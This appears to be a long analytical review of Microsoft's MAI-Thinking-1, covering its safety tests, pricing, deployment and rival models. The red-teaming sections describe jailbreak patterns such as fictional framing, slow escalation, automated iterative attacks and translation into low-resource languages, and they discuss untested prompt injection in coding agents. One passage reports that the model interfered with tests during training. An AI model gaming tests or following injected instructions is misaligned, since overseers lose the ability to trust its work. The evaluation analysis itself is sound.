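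The test also favours Microsoft's model. The judges apply Microsoft's policies, which MAI-Thinking-1 learned in training, while Sonnet learned Anthropic's. And the team used the same prompts to decide which versions of its model to keep. It gave more weight to prompts on which the model sometimes failed. This helps find weaknesses, but it means the scores don't estimate how often users will see a failure.

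Another problem is that the safety score is graded, and the audit had shown that a graded safety score could disagree with the verdict on whether an answer broke policy. Microsoft AI does not say whether the same judge produced the graded scores in the audit and in this test. If the same judge produced both, some answers that passed this test may still have broken policy.

Microsoft AI claims on its product page that the model offers "stronger safety on sensitive content without sacrificing helpfulness". This claim is too broad, because MAI-Thinking-1 led in only five of the eight categories on the company's own test. MAI-Thinking-1 and the model it was compared with both scored 88 on AIR-Bench, a public benchmark that checks answers against risks named in regulations and company policies.

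Every candidate for release had to reach a minimum score on a fixed set of safety tests and do no worse than the last accepted version. To set the minimum, the team plotted how safety, needless refusals and general quality traded off across its recent versions. It looked for the point where small gains in safety began to bring many more needless refusals and much lower quality, then set the minimum at a fixed percentile along that curve. A version that passes is therefore about as safe as the team's current methods can make it without an unacceptable rise in needless refusals or loss of quality. This kind of threshold can't show whether a version is safe enough for a particular use.

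### Resistance to adversarial prompts

People often disguise requests that a model should refuse. To test the model against such disguises, the team turned about 2,500 harmful scenarios into about 9,500 adversarial prompts at three levels of difficulty. The easiest prompts use one simple disguise. The middle group combine or restructure several disguises, or use other languages. In the hardest, which are adaptive, the attacker searches for wording that works or builds up to the request over several turns.

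The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better:

| Model | Single-step | Combined | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 4.4 | 17.6 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 | 17.4 | 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7 | 15.0 | 26.4 |

Microsoft AI describes its model's rates as low and comparable with those of the two Claude models, and "comparable" is fair. If the three groups were the same size, chance could easily explain a gap of up to about 2 points in the last two columns. By that standard, MAI-Thinking-1 tied with both Claude models on adaptive attacks and beat GPT-5.4. On combined attacks, it tied with Opus but did worse than GPT-5.4 and Sonnet. "Low" is harder to defend for any of the four models, since at least a quarter of the adaptive attacks worked on each.

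The rivals' results reflect their providers' safety filters, which block some requests or answers outside the model itself. Microsoft AI mentions no such filter for its own model, so MAI-Thinking-1 may have matched them with less protection. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary*, the company adds safety classifiers to products that use the model, and these could lower the success rates further.

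However, the team trained MAI-Thinking-1 on the same families of attack it used in the test, so the results show how well the model resists methods its developers already knew about. A new method could succeed more often, as Microsoft's red-teaming suggests.

### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, which can reveal weaknesses that a fixed set of prompts misses. Microsoft's internal red team of safety researchers and recruited annotators carried out fifteen rounds of testing during development and tried more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 policy categories. Each scenario ran for 5 to 10 turns, so the tester could keep trying after the model first refused.

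A few patterns accounted for most of the successful attacks, including fictional framing and slow escalation from an innocent opening. They recurred across testers and versions of the model, so the team treated the patterns, not the individual prompts, as the weakness to fix. Fictional framing was a particular problem for self-harm, and the team turned those cases into new training and test prompts.

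After the fixes, attack success across the highest-priority categories fell by about 22%. Microsoft AI gives separate figures for four areas:

| Area | Approximate fall in attack success |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (disguised requests) | 44% |
| Hate and fairness | 43% |
| Child safety | 30% |
| Mental health | 20% |

The company does not publish the rates before and after. If these are relative changes, as they appear to be, a drop from 50% to 39% and one from 10% to 7.8% would both count as 22%. The overall figure is close to the smallest of the four, so either mental health attacks made up most of the total, or some categories that Microsoft AI does not list improved by less than 20%.

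Microsoft's company-wide AI Red Team and outside firms did further testing, which covered automated attacks, misuse of code, mental health and languages other than English. They found two gaps, which the model's developers then worked on.

In one automated method, an attacking program keeps revising its request in response to the model's answers. The team ran this kind of attack on its own model to generate new training examples. Microsoft AI reports a large improvement, to a level comparable with the best models, but gives no figures for this method alone.

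In six languages with relatively little text available for training, the testers also obtained material that the model reliably refused to provide in English. The team translated successful English attacks into these languages and trained the model on the results. This closed much of the gap, but Microsoft AI acknowledges that less common languages remain a weakness, which fits the low weight it gave to languages other than English when it chose the pre-training data.

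### What Microsoft did not test

Microsoft AI acknowledges that its internal red team tested mainly in English, used other languages only occasionally to disguise requests, and did not test the model as an agent that uses tools. It also acknowledges that neither the red team nor the other testers ran structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which it declared out of scope for the release.

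A refusal test measures whether a model will help with something dangerous, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much it could help if it did. Testers might compare how far people get with a hazardous task with and without the model, or see whether it can carry out a cyberattack in a closed environment. The result determines how much protection the model needs. A 27% success rate for determined attackers is a nuisance if the model adds little to what a search engine provides, but alarming if its help would be valuable to someone building a weapon. Microsoft's results on CBRN subjects cover only refusals, so they do not show which case applies to MAI-Thinking-1.

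The missing agent tests matter more for everyday customers. In the model's catalogue entry, Microsoft AI recommends it for reading code, editing files and running tests, but says it has not evaluated the model for autonomous agents that act on untrusted content without oversight or outside controls. Coding agents regularly process untrusted content, such as bug reports, software packages and web pages written by strangers, and any of it could contain text intended to give the agent new instructions. Microsoft trained the model to rank conflicting instructions, but it reports no test of whether the model ignores instructions hidden in a file.

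A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still carry them out when it acts as an agent. A harmful request in a chat usually has to describe the harm, but an agent may reach the same result through a series of commands that each look routine. An agent can also cause damage without an attacker, for instance by deleting the wrong files. MAI-Thinking-1 sometimes interfered with tests during training. Microsoft has not published a measure of how often the finished model does something similar, or whether it tells the user when it has.

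Two tests from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark developed by Meta, use prompts designed to get a model to write code with known security flaws, and a program then checks the code. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 63 on both. Sonnet scored 62 when asked to write code and 56 when asked to continue code that was heading towards a flaw. If the score is the percentage of answers without a detected flaw, more than a third of MAI-Thinking-1's answers had one. The rate should be lower in ordinary work, where prompts aren't designed to produce flaws, but developers still need to check the model's code for security.

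### Microsoft's own safety framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in February, sets out a procedure for the tests that this release left out. It covers five capabilities: helping to make CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, working autonomously at an expert level, escaping human control, and manipulating people on a large scale.

The procedure has two stages. Microsoft first runs general benchmarks of skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, repeatedly from pre-training up to deployment. A model that shows frontier capabilities then goes through a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out its full ability by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. Microsoft rates each capability low, medium, high or critical. It can't release a model rated high or critical until safeguards reduce the risk to medium or low, and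 if that proves impossible, it says it will pause development.

Microsoft also promises to publish a model's risk classification, but neither the technical report nor the catalogue entry includes one for MAI-Thinking-1. The launch model card has no rating either, and refers readers to the technical report for safety.

The model may have fallen outside the framework. The first stage is mandatory for models covered by frontier AI laws, which set thresholds based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Pre-training and mid-training took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so reinforcement learning would have had to add about 3 × 10²⁴, or 43% more, to reach even the European threshold. That is possible for a job that used thousands of chips, but Microsoft doesn't publish how much compute reinforcement learning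 used.

Or the model may have gone through the first stage without showing frontier capabilities. It trailed the leaders on most benchmarks, and a model weaker than those already on sale adds less risk. But Microsoft wants this stage to use benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. Of the eight tests in the technical report's main table, only SWE-Bench Pro meets that condition, and Microsoft says its model matches the frontier on that test. That claim is hard to reconcile with the view that the model needed no closer look.

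Even a full assessment could not have rated MAI-Thinking-1's risk of loss of control or manipulation, because Microsoft has defined no risk levels for either and says it is still researching how to test for them. The levels for autonomy are broad. A model rated medium can do software tasks that take a person a few hours, while one rated high can do several days of general work or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level. MAI-Thinking-1's scores on bug fixes do not show where it falls between these levels.

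Such policies are now common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, compares those of twelve developers, including Microsoft. Developers differ more in what they publish about a particular model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports tests of dangerous capabilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation, and separate tests for loss of control. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card includes tests for forbidden content and for whether the model deceives users. Microsoft's published honesty tests for MAI-Thinking-1 cover factual accuracy but not whether the model is deceptive about its own actions.

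In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, praised OpenAI for strong external testing and Anthropic for solid tests of autonomous research and of scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims (*AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, 2026). It also criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development and for defining its thresholds in words instead of numbers. Microsoft also defines its thresholds in words. Some OpenAI and Anthropic models are stronger than MAI-Thinking-1, which gives those companies more reason to test them. But Grok's card shows that capability tests were an established part of a release before Microsoft launched its model.

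Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes stronger reviews before release and a rewritten internal standard. Microsoft says the new standard separates the duties of a model's developer from those of the company that deploys it. MAI-Thinking-1's catalogue entry follows the same division, making whoever connects the model to tools responsible for securing them. This is reasonable if the developer tells customers how the model behaves with tools, but Microsoft has told them little about how MAI-Thinking-1 does.

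### Humanist Superintelligence and the draft Code of Conduct

Microsoft presents its safety work as part of Humanist Superintelligence, its name for very capable AI that serves people without replacing them. In the launch post, Microsoft AI says its models must remain "subordinate technologies under human control". TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* quotes Suleyman telling the Build audience that this philosophy "shapes everything that we do". Gizmodo calls "Humanist Superintelligence" a slogan.

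Microsoft argues that a model that refuses legitimate requests is failing to serve people, and it trained and tested MAI-Thinking-1 accordingly. The model card also says that Microsoft built the model according to Humanist Superintelligence principles, which include human control. But the company reports no test of whether the model accepts correction, stops when told to or stays within its instructions during a long task, and the model's refusal rates are not evidence that it does.

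Microsoft set out more specific rules on 14 September 2026, when it opened a public consultation called *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) runs to 37 pages. Its overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that models must not help with CBRN weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations, produce violent or sexually explicit content, or try to evade human oversight. They also must not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

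Woollacott writes that Microsoft was not yet using the principles in training, so they did not shape MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and apply it to models from 2027. The code is therefore not a description of the current model, even where the two overlap, as they do on weapons.

The draft came out during an argument about the speed of AI development. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned in protest, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a slowdown. In the interview *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Suleyman called on laboratories to coordinate, which he said "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Anthropic had promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Suleyman pointed to unsolved problems with that idea, such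 as finding a neutral evaluator and agreeing on what the job involves, and declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. Microsoft has publicly disclosed much less about MAI-Thinking-1 than he called for, though it may have shared more in private.

In an early response to the code, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, Hennis (2026) points out that the code applies to the models Microsoft makes but not to those it hosts for other developers. For a company that uses both kinds through Microsoft's cloud, the code would therefore cover only some of its models.

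Enforcement is harder. Microsoft can check whether a model follows a rule against explicit content with the kind of judges it already uses, but testing a rule against resisting shutdown requires giving the model both the means and a reason to resist. In its February framework, Microsoft was still working out how to evaluate loss of control before release.

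## Getting access, paying for it and putting it to work

Businesses use MAI-Thinking-1 through Microsoft Foundry, the company's cloud platform for AI models. Six months after its announcement, the model is still in preview, so Microsoft makes fewer promises about it than it would about a finished product.

### From private to public preview

In June, developers had to apply for the private preview through an interest form. Microsoft AI opened the public preview in Foundry on 12 August. The model was still in preview in mid-November, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced a general release since. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol became generally available in Foundry on 17 November (Microsoft, 2026).

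At Build, the keynote speaker said Microsoft's new models would also come to OpenRouter, Fireworks and Baseten, three companies that give developers access to other firms' models. Only Baseten announced MAI-Thinking-1 by name. It took applications for early access in June and said the model would arrive "soon". None of the three appears to have made it generally available since then.

Microsoft has not named any product of its own that runs on MAI-Thinking-1. In the keynote, Microsoft AI listed PowerPoint, Teams and VS Code as products for its image, transcription and coding models, but about MAI-Thinking-1 it said only that there was "plenty more work to do as we get it into production".

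### What preview status means

Microsoft applies different rules to previews and to generally available models:

| | Preview | Generally available |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and interface | May change | Fixed |
| Lifetime | Typically at least 90 days, sometimes longer | 18 months |
| Notice before retirement | At least 30 days | At least 60 days |
| Use in production | Not recommended | Supported |

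When Microsoft retires a preview model, it moves customers to a replacement or shuts the model down. Microsoft doesn't guarantee that a preview will reach general availability, and its lifecycle policy contains no promise about uptime. A company that needs an uptime promise has to find one in its contract or keep a second model ready.

The usual 90 days ran out on 10 November, but MAI-Thinking-1 was not retired then. A week later it was still the only "Thinking" model in the menu on Microsoft AI's website. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a retirement date. Customers can look up the current retirement date for any Foundry model with a short program.

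A preview model can still be strong. In a retirement schedule from before August, Microsoft also listed Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 as previews, each with a retirement date in 2027. The label matters more for stability, because a prompt that works today may work less well after Microsoft changes the weights, and the version number may not reveal the change. Microsoft's catalogue lists the public model as 2026-06-01, the day before the announcement, although Microsoft opened the preview ten weeks later.

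Location also limits access. Microsoft usually offers a new model first as a global deployment, which may process a request in any of Microsoft's regions. Versions that keep processing inside a defined area, such as a group of countries, come later. Microsoft AI promised "multiple regions" on the product page in June, but Microsoft's *Foundry Models* pricing page has only a global entry for MAI-Thinking-1. The older MAI-DS-R1 has both a global and a regional entry. Microsoft's government clouds don't offer this type of global deployment.

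### What a developer gets

Developers reach the model through Chat Completions, an interface that OpenAI introduced and many other companies copied. The application sends a list of messages, and the model returns the next one. Much software already uses this format, so switching to MAI-Thinking-1 can be as simple as changing the address and the model's name. Baseten's sample code calls the model with OpenAI's Python library.

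The developer can add instructions that apply to the whole conversation, such as a required format or a list of subjects to avoid. The model accepts and produces only text, so another program has to turn a scanned contract or a recorded call into text first.

The context window holds 256,000 tokens, and a single reply can be up to 64,000 tokens long. If the window covers both the input and the reply, as is usual, leaving room for the longest reply limits the input to 192,000 tokens. On a later version of the product page, Microsoft AI adds that developers can set the model's reasoning effort and inspect its chain of thought.

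The interface also supports function calling, in which the developer describes functions and the model can write a request to use one. Microsoft AI states in the catalogue that the model has "no native tool interface", so the developer's application has to carry out any request, such as searching a database or running a command.

An example on the product page involves a customer who reports a damaged order 34 days after delivery and asks for a refund. With function calling, it could work like this:

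1. The application sends the question and describes a function that looks up the shop's return policy.
2. The model replies with the function's name and the details to look up.
3. The application decides whether to allow the request, runs the lookup and sends back the text. Refunds end after 30 days, but damaged goods qualify for a replacement for 60.
4. The model answers that the customer can have a replacement but not a refund.

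The developer controls what the model can do at the third step. If the application runs every request without checking it, a mistake by the model can delete a file or make a payment. Microsoft makes the developer responsible for limiting what the model can do.

### Uses that Microsoft rules out

Microsoft AI says nobody should rely on the model alone for a decision that could seriously affect someone's health, safety, legal position, finances, job, education or home. It also rules out applications designed to deceive, manipulate or spy on people. Languages the company has not systematically tested are out of scope, as are unsupervised agents that act on untrusted content.

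These limits restrict some of the uses Microsoft advertises. In the same catalogue entry, Microsoft calls the model especially strong at financial modelling and forecasting. Under the limits, an analyst may use it to build a forecast, but a lender should not rely on it alone to decide who gets a loan.

### The price

Microsoft charges by the token. LLMReference's *MAI-Thinking-1 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), a page in an online directory of models, listed the rates on 17 October as $2.00 per million tokens for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $8.00 for output. IntuitionLabs gives the same rates for input and output, but both sources are second-hand. Microsoft warns that the price also depends on the type of contract, purchase date and exchange rate.

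The product page has a mock-up of a customer service answer that shows a price of $0.002 per million tokens, a thousandth of the $2 input price. The designer may have meant $0.002 per thousand tokens, which equals $2 per million.

Cached input is cheap because the server has already processed it. A coding agent resends its whole history at every step, including the instructions, the files it has read and the results of its commands. Most of that text is unchanged from the previous step, so the server can reuse the keys and values it stored for attention.

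Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 25 steps and sends an average of 40,000 tokens each time, or 1 million in total. If 90% of the input comes from the cache and the model writes 50,000 tokens, the cost is:

$$(0.9 \times \$0.20) + (0.1 \times \$2.00) + (0.05 \times \$8.00) = \$0.78$$

The output accounts for $0.40 of this, more than half, although it is less than 5% of the tokens. Doubling the length of the reasoning would raise the cost of the task to $1.18. Caching affects the cost even more, since the task would cost $1.50 with only half the input cached and $2.40 with none of it cached.

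A buyer can price the same task on another model by substituting that model's three rates. But the token counts will probably change too, because models split text differently, take different numbers of steps and reason at different lengths.

### Cost per finished task

The agent may also fail, and a failed attempt costs money too. A better measure is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of tasks finished. If *c* is the cost of tokens per attempt, *h* the cost of having a person check the result and *p* the share of attempts that succeed, then:

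$$\text{Cost per finished task} = \frac{c + h}{p}$$

The table below compares MAI-Thinking-1 with two imaginary rivals. Rival A charges twice as much per token but uses half as many tokens. Rival B charges half as much and uses the same number. The success rates are also invented. The last column assumes that a developer who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per finished task | With checking |
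|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | $0.78 | 50% | $1.56 | $21.56 |
| Rival A | $0.78 | 75% | $1.04 | $14.37 |
| Rival B | $0.39 | 20% | $1.95 | $51.95 |

The models with the highest and lowest list prices swap places when ranked by cost per finished task. Once a person has to check the work, the success rate affects that cost far more than token prices do.

The same formula gives the most that a real rival's tokens could cost per attempt before MAI-Thinking-1 became cheaper per finished task. The next table lists these limits, using the success rates from Microsoft's June benchmarks and assuming that each attempt with MAI-Thinking-1 costs $0.78. The figures leave out the cost of checking.

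| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | $0.79 | $0.87 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | $0.86 | $0.85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | $1.11 | $1.13 |

A competing model can cost only slightly more than MAI-Thinking-1 and still save money on bug fixes, but it can cost over 40% more on terminal work. If every attempt also needs a $10 check, the most Opus can cost per attempt on terminal work and still save money rises from $1.11 to $5.33.

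Microsoft AI advertises the "best price-to-performance ratio" in the model's weight class but gives no cost per task to support the claim. Its *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) does compare a new security model with a competitor by cost per task. Microsoft also says GPT-6.2 Astra costs less per task than its predecessor because it is more accurate and writes fewer tokens.

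### Why the model is cheap to run, and when it isn't

Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter. MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters, so it needs about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, not counting the comparisons between tokens. A dense model with the same total of 962 billion parameters would need about 28 times as many.

The servers have to keep every expert loaded in memory, so the model's 1.9 terabytes of weights would need ten chips with 200 gigabytes each. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two would halve the memory needed, possibly with some loss of accuracy. The product page's claim that serving costs are close to those of a "mid-size dense model" is therefore reasonable for computation but not for memory.

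A busy service can spread the cost of that memory over many users. The chips load an expert's weights once and apply them to every token in the batch that uses that expert. Each token uses 8 of 512 experts, so a batch of 64 tokens gives each expert one token on average, and a batch of 4,096 gives it 64. With small batches, the chips spend much of their time loading weights for little work. This favours a large shared service like Foundry over a private copy that few people use.

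Microsoft also hopes to save money with Maia 200, its own chip for running AI models. The team optimised MAI-Thinking-1 for Maia 200 and compared the chip with Nvidia's GB200. In the keynote, Microsoft reported 1.4 times the performance per watt when its models run end to end on Maia 200, which means each token uses about 29% less electricity.

The speaker said this gain came on top of an earlier 30%, which Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* quotes as a "performance improvement". The speaker did not define the earlier figure, so it is safer not to multiply the two into a combined gain of 82%, which would be correct only if both measured the same thing.

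Microsoft made the comparison itself, and the result depends on the batch size, text length and number format. The comparison leaves out Nvidia's newer GB300 chip. Electricity is only part of the cost of serving a model, and customers who pay by the token gain from a more efficient chip only if Microsoft lowers its prices or offers more capacity.

### Copyright, data and customised versions

In June, Microsoft AI advertised "copyright protection" on the product page without explaining what it covered. The later version of the page does not mention it. If the phrase meant an indemnity, Microsoft would defend customers sued for copyright infringement over the model's output, or pay their losses. Indemnities usually have conditions, such as keeping the safety filters on. A customer should get written confirmation that any indemnity covers MAI-Thinking-1, including previews and customised versions.

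Microsoft's description of the training data as clean is no substitute for that, since much of the data came from public web pages and code. Baseten goes further, calling the data's history "auditable" and "commercially safe", but customers cannot audit sources that Microsoft does not name.

Under Baseten's plan, Microsoft would give Baseten the weights, and customers could fine-tune the model there on their own data, an arrangement that isn't available for most closed models. Baseten says that Microsoft would see neither the data nor the result, and that customers would control their own version. They would still depend on Baseten to run it, and it is unclear from the announcement whether they could move it elsewhere. Microsoft similarly promises that only the customer controls a model made with Frontier Tuning, its own customisation service.

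### Named customers

On its later product page, Microsoft AI shows the logos of Mayo Clinic, the education company Pearson, the consultancy McKinsey and the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb. It does not say what any of them does with MAI-Thinking-1 or give any results.

Microsoft also mentioned McKinsey and Mayo Clinic in the keynote. It said that a model tuned for McKinsey's tasks beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost, but did not say which model it had tuned, what the tasks were or who judged the answers. Mayo Clinic agreed to develop a new health model with Microsoft, which is a separate project from using MAI-Thinking-1.

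Microsoft itself reported a third result, saying that a model tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 while being up to ten times as efficient. According to a footnote, the tenfold figure is a projection from list prices and estimated differences in serving costs between models of different sizes. None of these examples shows how the standard MAI-Thinking-1 performs for a paying customer.

### Deciding whether to adopt it

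Because there is so little outside evidence on MAI-Thinking-1, a company has to produce its own. It can start by running about a hundred real tasks, whose correct results it already knows, on both MAI-Thinking-1 and its current model, with the same tools and limits. The test requires a Foundry account because Microsoft forbids work-related use of the free trial on its MAI Labs site.

A test of a hundred tasks can detect only large differences between models. If both models solve about half of the tasks, a gap of up to 14 percentage points could be chance, although giving both models the same tasks usually narrows that margin. Old tasks from public code repositories may have been in the training data, so private or recent ones are better. Prompts that staff have refined for the current model give it an advantage. Microsoft can change a preview, so the company testing it should record the date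 of each test and repeat a sample of the tasks before relying on the results.

The company can also work out the cost per finished task from the same runs if it records every token, retry and minute of checking. Cache use is the easiest part to get wrong. Servers keep old text in the cache for a limited time, so tests that run one after another may reuse far more input than real work with long pauses. Automatic checks can also understate the cost, because a bug fix that passes its tests at $0.78 may still take a developer an hour to tidy up. Microsoft could also change the price when the preview ends.

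Before a company sends confidential text to the model, its lawyers should check where Microsoft processes the text, how long Microsoft keeps it and what the copyright promise covers. The answers apply only to the product they checked, at the time they checked it. Terms for a generally available model may not cover a preview, and an agreement with Microsoft may not cover the same model on Baseten.

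Tool use should come last, because mistakes there can do the most damage and Microsoft has published little about them. A company adopting the model can start in an isolated copy of its systems with tools that only read, then add tools that change things and have a person approve each use. It should also hide instructions in some of the test files, such as a comment telling the agent to send a password elsewhere, to see whether the model obeys them.

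People who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, so supervision may weaken just as the company starts to trust the model. Even if an agent completes 100 test runs without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as 3%, by a standard statistical rule, or 30 a day at 1,000 daily runs. The company should therefore keep human approval for anything it cannot undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers.

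## Where the model stands among its rivals

When Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026, four rivals each had the best score on two of the eight tests in the technical report's main table: Claude Opus 4.6 on AIME 2025 and SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5.4 on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.6 on AIME 2026 and SWE-Bench Pro, and DeepSeek V4 on HMMT and LiveCodeBench. The table has many gaps, so a complete one might rank the models differently. It also omits GPT-5.5, although Microsoft compared a customised model with GPT-5.5 in the Build keynote. The Stack named GPT-5.5 and the Claude Opus 4 series as MAI-Thinking-1's intended competitors.

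Half of the best scores came from Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4, open-weight models that anyone can download. MAI-Thinking-1 had none of the best scores, but Microsoft argued that it did well for its size.

### What "weight class" means

Microsoft AI describes the model as "among the strongest in its class" on the product page and points to its active parameters. In the August update, it claims the state of the art for the model's "weight class". That term has no standard meaning, and the claim looks better or worse depending on how the class is defined.

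The closest rivals in the June table by active parameters are Kimi K2.6, with about 32 billion, and DeepSeek V3.2, with 37 billion. Kimi K2.6 beat MAI-Thinking-1 on all seven tests they share, and MAI-Thinking-1 beat DeepSeek V3.2 on four of five. MAI-Thinking-1 therefore ranks second of the three, which is consistent with "among the strongest" but not with "state of the art".

Kimi K2.6, with about 1 trillion total parameters, is the closest to MAI-Thinking-1 in size. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and gets similar scores, but MAI-Thinking-1 needs 40% more memory. The larger version of DeepSeek V4 is much bigger than MAI-Thinking-1, with 1.6 trillion parameters.

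For a customer who pays by the token, price sets the model's class, and neither parameter count matters directly. MAI-Thinking-1 costs $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. According to IntuitionLabs, Microsoft presents this as much cheaper than comparable frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro. In October, Microsoft AI (2026) called it "a mid-weight price" on its website. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists a Microsoft coding model, available by November, at a standard price of $1 and $5. Aleinikov's blog also lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at $3 and $15. MAI-Thinking-1's prices fall between the two, so its price class now includes at least one newer and cheaper model from Microsoft itself.

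### Models that customers can download

LLMReference lists MAI-Thinking-1 as proprietary, with unreleased weights. Companies that download Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 can run the model on their own machines, train it further and keep the same version for as long as they like. Companies that use MAI-Thinking-1 depend on a preview that Microsoft can change or retire.

Few companies will want to run a trillion-parameter model themselves. Most customers benefit from open weights mainly because many cloud companies can offer the same model and compete on price. Microsoft lists Kimi K2.6 in Foundry, where customers can compare it with MAI-Thinking-1.

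Microsoft's main answer to its rivals is that it can tell customers it built the model itself, without imitating another company's. Some buyers will also prefer an American supplier to a Chinese developer, whatever the scores. Microsoft has also begun to relax its control over the weights. Baseten planned to host MAI-Thinking-1 on its own servers, and Aleinikov lists MAI Licensed Weights, a programme for large companies, among the November announcements. Such a licence would give a customer more control than Foundry does, but less than a free download.

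### The newer models of December

By December 2026, MAI-Thinking-1's newer rivals were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K2.6. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first and Astra second on 17 November, and on 3 December its Progress Index ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models.

Artificial Analysis's main index can't place MAI-Thinking-1 among its rivals, because it shares no test with Microsoft's June results. Terminal-Bench comes closest to covering both MAI-Thinking-1 and newer models. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 46.0% on version 2.0, and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released between June and November, scored 78.7% on version 2.1 when Microsoft ran it in November. The versions and the agent software were different, so the 33-point difference doesn't measure the gap between the models. MAI-Thinking-1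 almost certainly trails Opus 5.5, though, since GPT-5.4 had already scored 75.1% on version 2.0 by June.

Microsoft has also changed the rivals it compares itself with, from Opus 4.6 in June to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in November. The November comparison was already going out of date when it was published, because Microsoft began selling GPT-6.2 Sol in Foundry that day.

### MAI-Base-2

Microsoft announced a larger base model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October. It is also a mixture of experts, with 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters active, and its training data included images. Pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

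Those figures allow a rough estimate of the computation. If each chip ran as fast as in the MAI-Base-1 run, and Microsoft again lost a tenth of the time to problems, the total is:

$$0.9 \times (38 \times 86{,}400) \times 16{,}000 \times (5 \times 10^{14}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{25}$$

That is about 3.5 times the compute used to pre-train MAI-Base-1 and well above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. MAI-Base-2 would fall below the threshold only if chip utilisation had been under 9%, compared with 20% for MAI-Base-1. It was unclear whether MAI-Thinking-1 had to go through the first stage of Microsoft's safety framework, but a model built on MAI-Base-2 almost certainly does.

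This much computation corresponds to about 49 trillion tokens by the six-operations rule. Microsoft had about 29 trillion different tokens for MAI-Base-1, so it must have collected more, repeated more or generated some, unless the chips ran much more slowly than assumed here. The image data may account for part of the difference. Microsoft used no synthetic text to pre-train MAI-Base-1, and customers who care about that may want to ask whether it was still the case.

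On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told staff that the new model was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train. Business Insider reported the meeting, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 repeated its account in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the comparison because Suleyman based it on confidential technical information about OpenAI's models. If he is right and the estimate above is accurate, OpenAI's model took about 10²⁶ operations to train.

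He also said that MAI-Base-2 needed a twelfth of the computation of an unnamed DeepSeek model. He probably meant an efficiency gain of the kind Microsoft calculates on its scaling ladder, since he can hardly have meant the total computation DeepSeek used. Twelve times 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations would train the larger DeepSeek V4 on nearly 1,000 trillion tokens, more than 30 times as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Base-1.

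### A score on OpenAI's scale

A public comparison with OpenAI followed in November. In an essay published on the 22nd, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers publish a common measure of pre-training, called log-perplexity. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants the measure to inform shared safety standards. It works like bits per byte, but averages over tokens instead of bytes:

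$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *pₜ* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lower scores are again better. The same day, Suleyman reported that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, according to Faisal's *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (2026). The other figures below are OpenAI's, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

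| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
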